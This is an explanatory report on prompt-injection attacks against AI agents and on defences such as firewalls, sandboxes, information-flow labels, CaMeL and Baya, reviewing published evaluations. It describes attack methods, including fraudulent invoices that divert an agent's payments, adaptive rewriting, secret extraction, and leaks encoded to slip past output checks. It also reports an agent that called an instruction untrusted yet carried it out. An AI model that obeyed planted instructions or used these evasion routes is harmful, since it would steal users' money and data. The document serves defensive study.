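Good evidence supports part of this reply. The systems in the 1999 evaluation missed many of the Windows NT attacks. Lippmann and colleagues found that rules written for each specific attack could detect all but two of the Windows NT attacks in the evaluation, with far fewer than ten false alarms a day. Those attacks were hard to detect mainly because nobody had studied them yet.

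Piet and colleagues tested weekly updates. Their current detector labelled each week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. They treated these labels as correct, added the prompts to the training data and trained a new detector for the following week. With false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts, these updates raised the detection rate over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7%. The rate was also 99.7% when people labelled every prompt, so the updates needed no human labelling after the first month.

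The method worked because most later jailbreaks were similar enough to earlier ones for the old detector to recognise them. It was less reliable when the first detector was weaker. Piet and colleagues tested this by starting with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month and allowing false alarms on 0.3% of harmless prompts. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels then reached 97.3%, compared with 99.8% for human labels. At the longest update interval they tried, retraining on the detector's own labels reached 95.5%, the same as never retraining.

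A truly unfamiliar attack is a bigger problem for this kind of retraining. If the current detector passes nine out of ten instances of a new attack family, those nine enter the training data labelled as harmless, and the next detector is trained to pass the attack. To correct this, the operator needs another way to find out that an attack has happened.

Piet and colleagues built a second system for this purpose, called active monitoring. When one of the model's answers appears harmful, the system takes the prompt that produced it, replaces the harmful request with ten others and runs each version through a small model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, it classifies the prompt as a reusable jailbreak. Among the computer-generated attacks that got a harmful answer, it caught 51% in one family and 79% in the other, far more than the retrained detector. Analysts could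 then add these attacks to the detector's training data.

Active monitoring starts only after the model has given a harmful answer. Piet and colleagues accept that it may miss a new jailbreak on its first use, but expect it to catch a widely used one soon afterwards. This delay may be tolerable for a chatbot, where one harmful answer often does limited damage, but an agent that pays bills may already have sent the money. Their system also relies on a moderation tool that recognises harmful text, and the record of a diverted payment contains none. The company might not learn of the theft until its electricity supplier complains about the unpaid bill.

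Suppose the complaint arrives 30 days after the payment, and the vendor updates its firewall once a week. If complaints are equally likely on any day, the next update is on average 3.5 days away, so the new attack goes unlisted for about 33.5 days. Daily updates would cut this to about 30.5 days. Most of the delay is the time it takes somebody to notice the attack, which more frequent updates don't shorten.

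How much the updates help depends on how the attacker uses those 33 days. If a gang sends the same fraudulent invoice to thousands of companies over a year, the first victims lose money, but an update can protect most of the rest. The update comes too late if the gang sends all the invoices in one morning. A thief who writes an attack for a single company needs it to work only once, so an update based on that theft can protect only other companies or later payments.

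## What happens when the attacker adapts to the firewall?

A thief targeting one company can send a fake invoice, see that no money arrives, change the wording and try again. An adaptive test imitates this process, which a static test can't do however many attacks it contains.

Let p(a) be the probability that attack a passes the firewall and achieves its goal. A static test estimates the average p(a) over the attacks that the testers collected. An adaptive attacker looks for one attack with a high p(a), so an adaptive test measures the highest p(a) that a search can find in a given number of tries. The average can be low while the maximum is high, as in Dorzhiev's robot test, where an attacker trying the 19 altered versions in turn would have found one that worked every time.

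Feedback can make an attacker's search much shorter. Suppose an attack has five features with ten options each, and only one of the 100,000 combinations gets through. An attacker who learns only whether each try failed needs about 50,000 tries on average. If the response also shows whether a particular feature was right, the attacker can work out the features one at a time, in at most 50 tries. Real firewalls rarely reveal this much, but a partly successful attack can still show an attacker what to try next.

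### From 0% to 30% with the same firewall

In the clearest example, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) built two simple firewalls and then attacked one of them much harder than the standard benchmarks do (*Indirect Prompt Injections*). Each firewall is a language model with short instructions and no special training. The Minimizer receives the user's request and a proposed tool call, and removes any information the tool doesn't need. The Sanitizer receives the user's request and a tool's output, and rewrites the output without anything that looks like an injected instruction. For the electricity bill, the Minimizer should remove the bank statement from an outgoing email, and the Sanitizer should give the agent the invoice without the instruction to pay a different account.

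On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, 57.7% of attacks succeeded without a firewall. The Minimizer cut this to 18.2% and the Sanitizer to 0%. Using both also gave 0%, but the Minimizer sometimes removed information that a task needed, so the agent completed only 58.4% of its tasks when no attack was present, compared with 74.1% with the Sanitizer alone. The Sanitizer worked better alone, so the team used it that way on three more benchmarks.

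| Benchmark | Attack success, no firewall | Attack success, Sanitizer | Benign utility, no firewall | Benign utility, Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | not measured | not measured |
| Agent Security Bench | 67.5% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe these results as perfect security on all four benchmarks, which overstates the result on the last one. They explain that many of the remaining successful attacks there involve tools that look harmless, so the Sanitizer has nothing to remove, but the benchmark counts any use of those tools as a successful attack. The result didn't depend on GPT-4o doing the rewriting. With either of two other models in the Sanitizer, attack success on AgentDojo stayed below 0.7%.

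The firewall let almost no attacks through on four independent benchmarks. The team asked why such a simple defence did so well, and found faults in three of the benchmarks.

Some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information that the task requires. In one case, the planted text replaces the amounts on a bill, so the agent can't pay the bill even if it ignores the attack. AgentDojo also marks some completed tasks as failures, for example when an agent sends the right message along with an extra one. Correcting these faults raised the undefended agent's task completion rate under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. Anyone who used the old scores would therefore have overestimated how much attacks harm ordinary work.

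Agent Security Bench has a more serious fault. It adds the attacker's tools to the set the agent has chosen to use, then counts the attack as successful if the agent calls one. Bhagwatkar and colleagues instead let the agent choose from all the tools, including the attacker's, and report that attack success without a defence fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. In their detailed results, the undefended figure is 67.5% and the 73.6% comes from a run with markers around the tool output, but the fall is large either way.

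With GPT-4o as the agent, this correction greatly reduces the number of attacks the firewall can be credited with stopping. On the original benchmark, the Sanitizer lowered the attack success rate from 67.5% to 16.3%, so it seemed to stop about half of all attacks. On the corrected version, it lowered the rate from 9.25% to 2.6%, less than seven percentage points. Most of the attacks it had seemed to stop would have failed anyway against an agent that picked its own tools. The firewall still stopped many attacks when the agent was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For that model, the correction only lowered undefended attack success from 62.6% to 52.9%, and the Sanitizer then cut it to 7.3%.

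InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent completes its tasks, so a firewall that deleted every tool output would get a perfect score. On τ-bench, an ordinary injection classifier also cut attack success to 0%, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 51.7% to 6.9%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers evaluate security with their corrected version of AgentDojo instead of InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench.

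They also considered the benchmark attacks too weak, so they wrote stronger ones and tested the firewall in three stages on AgentDojo's tasks in the messaging program Slack. An attack moved to the next stage only if the firewall had stopped it. The first stage used one of AgentDojo's own attacks. The second used seven new templates, written to look less like familiar injections. In the third, a language model revised the attack up to ten times, using a description of the defence, examples of earlier successes and failures, and the defence's response to its last attempt. For comparison, they ran the same stages against PromptArmor, a rival defence in which a language model finds and deletes suspected injections.

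| Stage | Additional attacks that succeeded, PromptArmor | Additional attacks that succeeded, Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing benchmark attack | 8.0% | 0% |
| Seven new templates | 64.0% | 12.5% |
| Up to ten revisions | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Total | 75.5% | 30.0% |

The attack success rate against the Sanitizer rose from 0% to 30% without any change to the firewall. Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe its failures as non-trivial only in the third stage, but the new templates had already beaten it in one case out of eight (12.5%). Those templates were fixed in advance, so this part of the increase came from unfamiliar attacks, as did the falls in the previous section. The remaining 17.5 percentage points came from adaptation, which beat the Sanitizer in a fifth of the cases it had blocked until then.

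PromptArmor's 3.5% in the third stage is weak evidence that it resisted adaptation, because only 28% of the cases were left by then and the revisions succeeded in one in eight of those. It was weakest against the new templates, even though the published success rate of attacks against it on AgentDojo was 0.47%. The comparison may favor the Sanitizer somewhat, because the same team designed the Sanitizer, the templates and the adaptive attacker. The 30% also shouldn't be taken as an average for AgentDojo, since Slack was the part of the benchmark where the undefended GPT-4o agent was easiest to attack.

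### Do other defences show the same gap?

Earlier in 2025, Jia, Shao and colleagues argued in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that developers were claiming success based on poor tests. Several had tested their defence mainly against one injected instruction, which told the model to print a particular short phrase. A model can learn to resist that instruction without learning to resist a request for a bank statement. Many developers of detectors had not tested against adaptive attacks at all.

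Some evaluations had reported only the AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. But a firewall has to block every text that scores above some threshold, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee that its builders will find a threshold that works on the texts it later receives. Jia and colleagues found detectors with high AUCs that still missed many attacks, raised many false alarms, or both.

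When retested, five recent defences all failed against existing attacks in at least some settings. They included Meta's PromptGuard and a method that trains a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's. Adaptive attacks did more damage than existing ones to the three defences that retrain the model, and PromptGuard and the other detector were largely ineffective against adaptive attacks.

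In a larger comparison, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight defences, including its own, against five kinds of fixed attack and six kinds of adaptive attack on AgentDojo. With a small Qwen model as the agent, the best fixed attack against each of the seven existing defences succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

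Some of that 20-point gap could come from cases that were harder to defend, rather than from adaptation. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, because adaptive attacks take much more computation. They chose 40 cases in which a simple attack had already succeeded when the agent had no defence.

A safer method is to compare each defence with the undefended agent on the same cases. The table does this for the Qwen model, using averages over all the attacks of each type. The last two columns give the share of successful attacks that the defence removed.

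| Defence | Fixed attacks, 420 cases | Adaptive attacks, 40 cases | Reduction, fixed | Reduction, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | | |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 69% | 13% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 90% | none |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 88% | 35% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 89% | 61% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 91% | 91% |

PIGuard, a classifier that checks tool output, cut the number of successful fixed attacks by nine-tenths but made no measurable difference to adaptive ones. The undefended agent faced the same 40 cases, so the result can't be explained by the cases being harder. PIGuard also didn't help against adaptive attacks when the agent was a Llama model, where they succeeded 18.8% of the time with PIGuard and 14.2% with no defence. MELON, which compares the agent's actions with those of a hidden second run, kept some of its effect against adaptive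 attacks. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in tool output, kept more of its effect than MELON did.

Even the fixed attacks gave very uneven results. PromptGuard stopped every attack in two of the five categories, but 31.2% of attacks in another category succeeded. A developer who happened to test only those two could have reported zero bypasses.

RETA, He and colleagues' own method, trains the agent's model instead of adding a firewall around it. The model learns to write out, before each tool call, whether the call follows from the user's request. A second model generates the training attacks. It earns a reward for attacks that work and an extra reward for attacks unlike earlier ones.

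In one of their experiments, a version of the defence trained only on a short list of fixed attack templates gave little protection against other attacks. It lowered the success rate of five other kinds of fixed attack from 33.3% to 26.0%, and that of the strongest adaptive attack from 57.5% to 50.0%. Training on the wide, deliberately varied set of machine-generated attacks protected much better, cutting these rates to 4.2% and 17.5%. The full method cut them to 2.9% and 7.5%.

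RETA's low attack success rates are based on few cases. The 2.9% average for adaptive attacks is seven successes in 240 trials, and He and colleagues tested their own method. Under adaptive attack, the agent also completed fewer tasks with RETA (55.8%) than with MetaSecAlign (69.2%). In some of the remaining failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrusted and then carried it out, so a correct judgement in its reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will act accordingly.

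*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that defences that do well against fixed attacks can fail once attackers optimise against them, and He and colleagues present their findings as an extension of that paper.

### How many attempts does it take?

An adaptive attacker's success rate means little without the number of attempts. A test that stops after 50 attempts may miss a serious failure that 500 would reveal. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tracked the success rate over unusually long attacks in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells such testing.

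The team placed three made-up secrets, such as an access token, in a chatbot's hidden instructions. A second language model tried to extract them. It sent ten attacks per round, saw only the chatbot's replies, and used the most successful attempts to write the next ten. Each reply received a score from 0 to 1, with 0.30 for each secret it contained and smaller amounts for the chatbot's name or a phrase from the instructions. The team tested eight configurations with defences and one without. The table shows when each defended configuration first reached a score of at least 0.9, which the team counts as a critical leak.

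| Defence | First critical leak | Attacks by then, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules and a model that screens each prompt | Round 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the instructions | Round 49 | 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | Round 84 | 840 |
| Ranking of the developer's instructions above the user's | Round 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the instructions | Round 277 | 2,770 |
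| All defences except the outgoing check | None in 500 rounds | 5,000 |
| Check on outgoing text | None in 500 rounds | 5,000 |
| All defences combined | None in 500 rounds | 5,000 |

The first defence to fail is the one most like a conventional agent firewall, a set of pattern rules backed by a language model. The order of failure is only a rough guide to how strong each defence is, because the five that failed seem to have had only one long run each, and a lucky attack could have made any of them fail earlier.

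Leak scores stayed near zero for many rounds, then rose above 0.9 in a single round. With security rules at both ends of the instructions, the worst leak in the first 250 attacks scored 0.05, which is one phrase from the instructions, but a later attack on the same defence scored 0.95. A tester who had stopped at 250 could reasonably have concluded that the secrets were safe.

Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, but their results for combined defences are less bleak. With everything except the outgoing check in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10. A single secret would have scored 0.30, so this combination never gave one away, as far as the scoring could detect.

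The check on outgoing text, which blocks any reply containing part of the hidden instructions, was the only single defence with no leaks. The team tested it alone and with all the other defences, running each setup three times for 500 rounds, and reports zero leaks in 15,000 attacks. That figure may be for each setup, since six runs of 5,000 attacks would total 30,000. The check doesn't need to recognise an attack, so the attacker's phrasing made no difference.

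The method did require an exact list, in advance, of what to protect. The team gave it the text of the instructions, including the three secret values. Such a list is much easier to complete than a list of attacks, because the operator put the protected items in the system. An operator can also list passwords and access tokens, but it's harder to list the contents of a bank statement that arrives next month. The method doesn't help with the diverted payment, because no secret leaves the company.

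Finding zero leaks in 15,000 attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems. The scoring and the check both looked for leaks by searching for matching text, so a reply that disclosed a secret in other words or in an encoded form would have passed the check and been scored as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which is the same one that Glukhov and colleagues' theorem on disguised outputs relies on. The test shows that the check reliably blocks literal copies, which one could almost have predicted from its design. It doesn't show how often the attacker obtained a secret in some other form.

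The number of attempts needed also varied by model. With no added defence, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each disclosed everything within ten rounds, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score, which it received for a reply containing all three secrets. Deep and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude's greater resistance. But each model also served as its own attacker, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a weaker or less willing attacker.

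### Are the attackers in these tests realistic?

Vendors can fairly object that some of the tests give the attacker advantages no real thief has. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' attacker received a description of the firewall and saw its response to each attempt. The attacker in the tests by He and colleagues saw everything the agent did. Somebody who emails a false invoice learns, at most, whether the money arrives. Sending hundreds of odd invoices to one accounts department would also attract attention long before the thief found one that worked.

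The objection is weaker against Deep and colleagues' test, because anyone who talks to a public chatbot sees its replies. It doesn't apply to the seven fixed templates in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' second stage, because these needed no feedback from the target. Those templates account for most of PromptArmor's failures.

The budgets were not very large either. When He and colleagues limited queries, they allowed between 80 and 260 per case, and their attacking models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A criminal group could run attacks on this scale. The main difficulty would be avoiding notice, and there are at least two ways to overcome it.

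An attacker can install an open-source firewall such as Munirathinam's prompt-shield and privately test attacks against it for weeks. They may also be able to buy a commercial product through an ordinary-looking company. The victim then sees only the finished attack, which may still fail because the victim's agent can have a different model, tools and instructions from the attacker's copy. A vendor can make practice harder by limiting who gets access and how many attempts they can make, but some of the protection then comes from those limits, and the buyer should know this.

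A gang can also spread its attempts over many targets. If a thousand companies use the same firewall, the gang can send one invoice to each of 200 of them, see which ones pay, and revise the wording for the rest. Each company sees only one strange email. The gang gets about as many attempts as the laboratory attacker, but learns much less from each.

The weight an adaptive result deserves therefore depends on what attackers stand to gain and how easily they can get hold of the firewall. The static figure may be closer to what a small business experiences if it mostly receives copied scams. If a company's agent can make large payments behind a widely sold firewall, the adaptive figure is the better guide, though it could still be too low. Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped after ten revisions and Deep and colleagues after 500 rounds, but a real attacker with enough to gain could continue longer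 or use a better model.

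## Which designs can stop attacks nobody has listed?

An attacker can reword a fraudulent invoice endlessly, but the agent's payment tool can only send an amount of money to an account. An operator can list and restrict the actions an agent's tools permit, even though nobody can list every way to deceive the agent. A firewall that restricts actions therefore applies the same limits whether or not the attack is in a catalogue, and however often the attacker has revised it.

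Ranum's list of permitted programs applied an older principle, default deny. Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that a system should refuse any access that has not been expressly granted. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, base a firewall for coding agents on this and other principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. One is that a system must check every access to every object, since an attacker needs only one unchecked route. Another is that protection mechanisms should be small and simple, because a mistake that leaves a route open causes no trouble in normal use and so goes unnoticed.

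Default deny can support a property guarantee, an assurance that a particular outcome cannot occur under any attack, as long as the stated assumptions hold. The impossibility theorems don't rule this out, because the firewall also refuses some honest actions.

### Rules on tool calls and human approval

Ordinary code between the model and its tools can enforce a permission policy. When the agent tries to pay the thief, the firewall refuses the call because the account number isn't on the customer's list of approved payees. It could also refuse payments over €150 and emails to anyone except the supplier.

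The guarantee is only that no payment through this tool goes to an account outside the list or exceeds the limit. It holds only if the tool is the agent's only way to move money, the agent can't change the list, and the code that checks the call is correct. Gaps in these conditions are easy to overlook. For example, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, point out that a malicious add-on to an agent like OpenClaw can replace a trusted tool with its own program. The firewall then approves a call to the tool it has on record, but the add-on's program runs instead.

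Some evidence suggests that rules on actions hold up better than classifiers when the attacker adapts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker who repeatedly rewrites an injection and learns only how many times each version succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five of the defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but the rewritten attacks succeeded more often against all of them except Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls. For PIGuard, the classifier that also did badly against adaptive attacks in He and colleagues' tests, the rate rose from 0% to 28.0%.

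A fixed list of payees also blocks the first payment to a new plumber. The firewall can hold such a payment and ask the customer instead of refusing it. It shows the account number and amount from the pending call, for example in the bank's app, and stores the answer where the model can't write. An email claiming that the customer has already agreed has no effect, because the firewall checks its own record. This design guarantees that no payment to a new account runs without a recorded approval for that account and amount.

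*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies a similar method to private data. Its interceptor, FlowSeal, allows messages to trusted recipients, blocks messages to untrusted ones, and can ask the data's owner for consent in other cases. A separate language model compares the proposed message with the protected records, and whether the owner is asked seems to depend partly on the result.

Approval protects the customer only if the customer notices that the account is wrong. *APPA* (2026) warns of approval fatigue, the tendency to accept requests without reading them when there are too many. A customer who sees one new payee a month may check the number, but someone who approves forty tool calls a day probably won't. The display must also be accurate. Hegelich and colleagues note that hidden characters can make the command on the screen look different from the one that will run, so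 their firewall cleans the text before showing it.

### Sandboxes with restricted network access

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, passwords and network addresses a program can use. Suppose the planted text leads the agent to write a short program that uploads the bank statement to the thief's server. If the sandbox permits connections only to the bank and the company's mail server, the upload fails. Nothing inside the sandbox can open a file or reach an address that the operator hasn't permitted, as long as everything the agent runs is inside and the sandbox software has no exploitable fault.

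The sandbox doesn't stop the diverted payment, which reaches the bank over a permitted connection. The statement could also leave by email through the permitted mail server, unless a policy restricts the recipients.

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four open-source agents in May 2026. The attacker was either someone who could send the agent messages or the author of an add-on. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, meaning that they achieved their goal within three trials.

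| Target of the attack | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Separation between users and between add-ons | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on messages and web access | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs and security audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

OpenClaw has no sandbox by default, and all five sandbox attacks succeeded against it. Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default, but it stopped all five attacks when the team switched it on. IronClaw and NemoClaw each failed once because their developers had made minor mistakes in applying the protection. IronClaw's total is low partly because four of the attacks targeted features it doesn't have.

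Two attacks worked on all four agents. One extracted another user's data, and the other sent messages to people the agent had no reason to contact. None of the agents had any protection against these attacks, and a stronger sandbox alone wouldn't have helped. A sandbox can't keep two users' data apart if both are inside it.

### Fixed rules, pattern rules and a judge on the same cases

Hegelich and colleagues' firewall combines permission policies, sandbox limits and labels on data, all enforced by ordinary code. They compared it with a set of pattern rules and a language-model judge on 252 test cases for coding agents, 132 hostile and 120 legitimate.

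| Defence | Attacks blocked, of 132 | Legitimate calls blocked, of 120 | Median time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 58 (43.9%) | 0 | 0.007 ms |
| Model judge | 132 (100%) | 118 (98.3%) | 142 ms |
| Fixed rules, first version | 124 (93.9%) | 0 | 0.03 ms |
| Fixed rules, after five additions | 132 (100%) | 0 | 0.03 ms |

The judge blocked every attack by blocking nearly every call. It was a small model, with 4 billion parameters and simple instructions. Hegelich and colleagues accept that a leading model would wrongly refuse far fewer calls, so the comparison is a poor guide to how well judges can do.

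The fixed rules' perfect score is also weak evidence, because the team reached it by adding rules for attacks that the first version had missed. The first version blocked all 43 attacks aimed at escaping the sandbox or reaching forbidden network addresses, where its rules mostly permit listed resources and refuse the rest. Five of its eight misses involved file contents or credential formats that were absent from its lists of dangerous patterns. The other three were commands that would have done nothing because of how the firewall runs programs. The real failures therefore occurred where the rules relied on a list of known dangers. The same team designed the firewall and the test cases, so an outsider's attacks might have found other gaps.

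### Tracking where data came from

A policy that checks each call separately can miss an attack made up of permitted steps. In one of Hegelich and colleagues' cases, one agent reads a secret and writes an altered copy to a shared file, and a second agent sends the file's contents to a permitted website. Information-flow tracking can catch this by labelling data at its source and carrying the labels over to anything made from it. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which record how sensitive data is and limit who may receive it, from integrity labels, which record how trustworthy it is and limit what it may influence.

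A simple version gives each piece of data a label (t, s), where t is 0 for trusted data and 1 for untrusted, and s is 0 for public data and 1 for secret. Anything made from data labelled (t₁, s₁) and (t₂, s₂) gets the label (max(t₁, t₂), max(s₁, s₂)), so it is only as trusted as its least trusted source and as secret as its most secret one.

The invoice, which came from outside, has the label (1, 0), and the bank statement has (0, 1). If the payment tool accepts only account numbers with t = 0, it rejects any number copied from the invoice. If the email tool blocks anything with s = 1 from going to an outsider, the statement can't be emailed to one. These rules guarantee that no untrusted value determines who gets the money and no secret reaches an unauthorised recipient, but only if the labels are correct at the source and updated correctly at every later step.

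The updates are difficult when a language model processes the data, because any text in its context may influence anything it writes. The cautious solution is to treat all its output as untrusted once it has read one untrusted document. *APPA* explains that this can leave an agent stuck for the rest of its task. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), APPA tries to avoid this by continuing the work in isolated branches.

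Hegelich and colleagues measured the problem with 12 attacks and 12 legitimate jobs, each five steps long.

| Method | Attacks blocked, of 12 | Legitimate jobs blocked, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that checks each call separately | 8 | 0 |
| A single warning flag for untrusted or secret data | 12 | 10 |
| Separate labels for trust and secrecy | 12 | 0 |

In the ten blocked jobs, the agent first read something from outside, such as a bug report, and could then no longer edit code. The more detailed labels let it summarise the report, edit files and run tests in isolation, but not open network connections. The summary could still contain the attacker's instruction, so the protection comes from limiting what the agent can do afterwards. The perfect score in the last row is less reliable than the difference between the other two rows, because it comes from 24 cases that the firewall's designers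 wrote.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) avoids much of this difficulty by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on the two-model design in Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). The privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text instead.

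Willison later explained a flaw in this design. For example, a user might ask the agent to send Bob a document, when Bob's address is in the notes of a meeting. The quarantined model has to find the address, and planted text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then performs the actions the user wanted, but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL adds a program and records of where each value came from. For the electricity bill, the privileged model receives only the request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that opens the supplier's latest email, uses the quarantined model to extract the amount, takes the supplier's account number from the customer's address book and pays the bill. An interpreter runs the program step by step and records that the amount came from an email. Before each tool call, it checks the values and their origins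 against the operator's policies.

The planted instruction to forward the bank statement has no effect, because no step in the program sends email. If the program had taken the account number from the invoice, a policy requiring payees to come from the address book could still stop the payment.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity: the agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may decide which of the plan's existing branches runs, but can't add a new one. The second is that the operator's policies apply to every tool call. The guarantee assumes that the request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and that the interpreter works correctly. Control-flow integrity without suitable policies would still let an attacker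 change an account number.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others, using five models and no policies. The attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. But they also constructed an attack that succeeds even though each agent's own protection works as designed. In it, one agent fetches job applicants' details from a database that contains a planted instruction. A coordinating agent summarizes the result in a message to a third agent, which sends notifications. The third agent's privileged model treats the whole message as its user's request, so it follows the planted instruction and emails the details to an outsider.

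CaMeL assumes that requests are trustworthy, which was false for the third agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any such system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity as a whole. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, and the receiving agent's privileged model can't read the data. This lowered attack success to 0.0% but also reduced the number of completed tasks, though only modestly for the strongest models. The flaw was hard to see from the 0.2% result and becomes clear only when one examines what the guarantee assumes.

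### Web agents that plan before they read

Planning in advance is harder on the web, where an agent usually learns what it can do by looking at the page. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) presents Baya, an agent that writes its whole program before opening the live website. For each site, the researchers prepared a documented list of operations, such as searching for a product or adding it to a basket. A model writes a program from these operations and tests it on simulated responses. A separate process then runs the program on the real site. If it fails, the model receives an error message without any of the site's content and can revise the program up to three times.

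Baya guarantees that text on a website can't add operations to the program. This assumes that the site's operator is honest, that the operations do what their descriptions say, and that error messages never repeat text written by the site's users.

None of the 84 attacks in the security test influenced Baya's actions with any of three models. Attacks influenced an ordinary web agent, which chooses each action after reading the page, in 25.5% of cases, or 16.2% when it could also use Baya's operations. But these figures count any step towards the attacker's goal. Attackers fully achieved their goals in only one of the twelve combinations of ordinary agent, model and site, where they succeeded 5.6% of the time. Because attacks so rarely succeeded fully even against the ordinary agents, Baya's design is a better reason to trust it than its score of zero.

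Protection reduced the number of completed tasks in some tests but not others. On 581 ordinary web tasks, Baya completed 77.8%, compared with 55.1% for the ordinary agent and 66.7% for the version with access to the operations. Chow and colleagues suggest that a complete program built from focused operations may be more reliable than choosing one action at a time. But on the administration pages of an online shop, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 78.7% of tasks with Baya and 89.3% when it chose one action at a time with the same operations. In the security test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 61.1% of the legitimate tasks on a discussion forum with Baya, compared with 91.7% for the agent with access to the operations.

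Baya also averaged 327 seconds and $0.70 per task, compared with 87 seconds and $0.34 for that agent. These figures exclude the work of preparing each site's operations by hand, which someone has to redo when the site changes.

Baya can't carry out a request such as "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says", because the actions depend on text the agent hasn't read yet. This is Baya's largest loss, but it doesn't appear in the task score because the benchmark contains no tasks of this kind, according to an earlier analysis cited by Chow and colleagues. Real users do make such requests. Ma and colleagues argue that people typically leave some details to the agent instead of specifying every action and value, so Baya's losses in an office could be much higher than on the benchmark.

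### What still gets through

Suppose the company uses all these controls, and a dishonest supplier sends a bill for €140 instead of €84. The account is on the approved list and the amount is below the limit, so the payment goes through. The agent has followed the user's plan but relied on false information. Chow and colleagues call this outcome manipulation and exclude it from Baya's guarantee. Their example is a seller whose text leads an agent to buy a counterfeit.

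Permitted actions can also cause harm when combined. In an example from *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), a user asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a colleague. The agent does both, but sensitive data from the application ends up in the report. A policy that checks only the recipient would allow the email, but correct labels could stop it.

People who write and maintain the rules make mistakes. If a clerk adds the thief's account to the approved list after a convincing phone call, the firewall will let the payment through. If an operator restricts transfers but forgets that the agent can also issue refunds, an attacker can use refunds instead. Pirch and colleagues found that running these agents securely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration, which they don't think can be expected of an average user.

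The code that applies the rules can be faulty too. Pirch and colleagues count over 100 recorded vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025, five of them critical. One of OpenClaw's security audits recognises only one of several valid ways to write a risky command.

Data can also lose its label inside the model's context. All four agents in Pirch and colleagues' study put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, where the output of one tool can affect how the agent uses the next. If a system labels files but not the text in the context, a secret loses its label as soon as the agent reads the file and paraphrases it. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026), a July study of reusable packages of instructions and tools for agents, lists two related threats: moving sensitive information between trusted and untrusted contexts, and altering data before sending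 it so that monitoring software doesn't recognise it. If an agent has long-term memory, labels also have to survive from one session to the next.

### Is a detector still worth having?

These controls help least when a task needs wide permissions. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a paper by researchers from IBM, Google and other organisations, which recommends designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. The researchers consider this a valuable trade-off, but a user who wants an assistant to handle whatever arrives in the inbox can't accept it. Such a user is also especially exposed to attacks. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine the action than when the user specified it.

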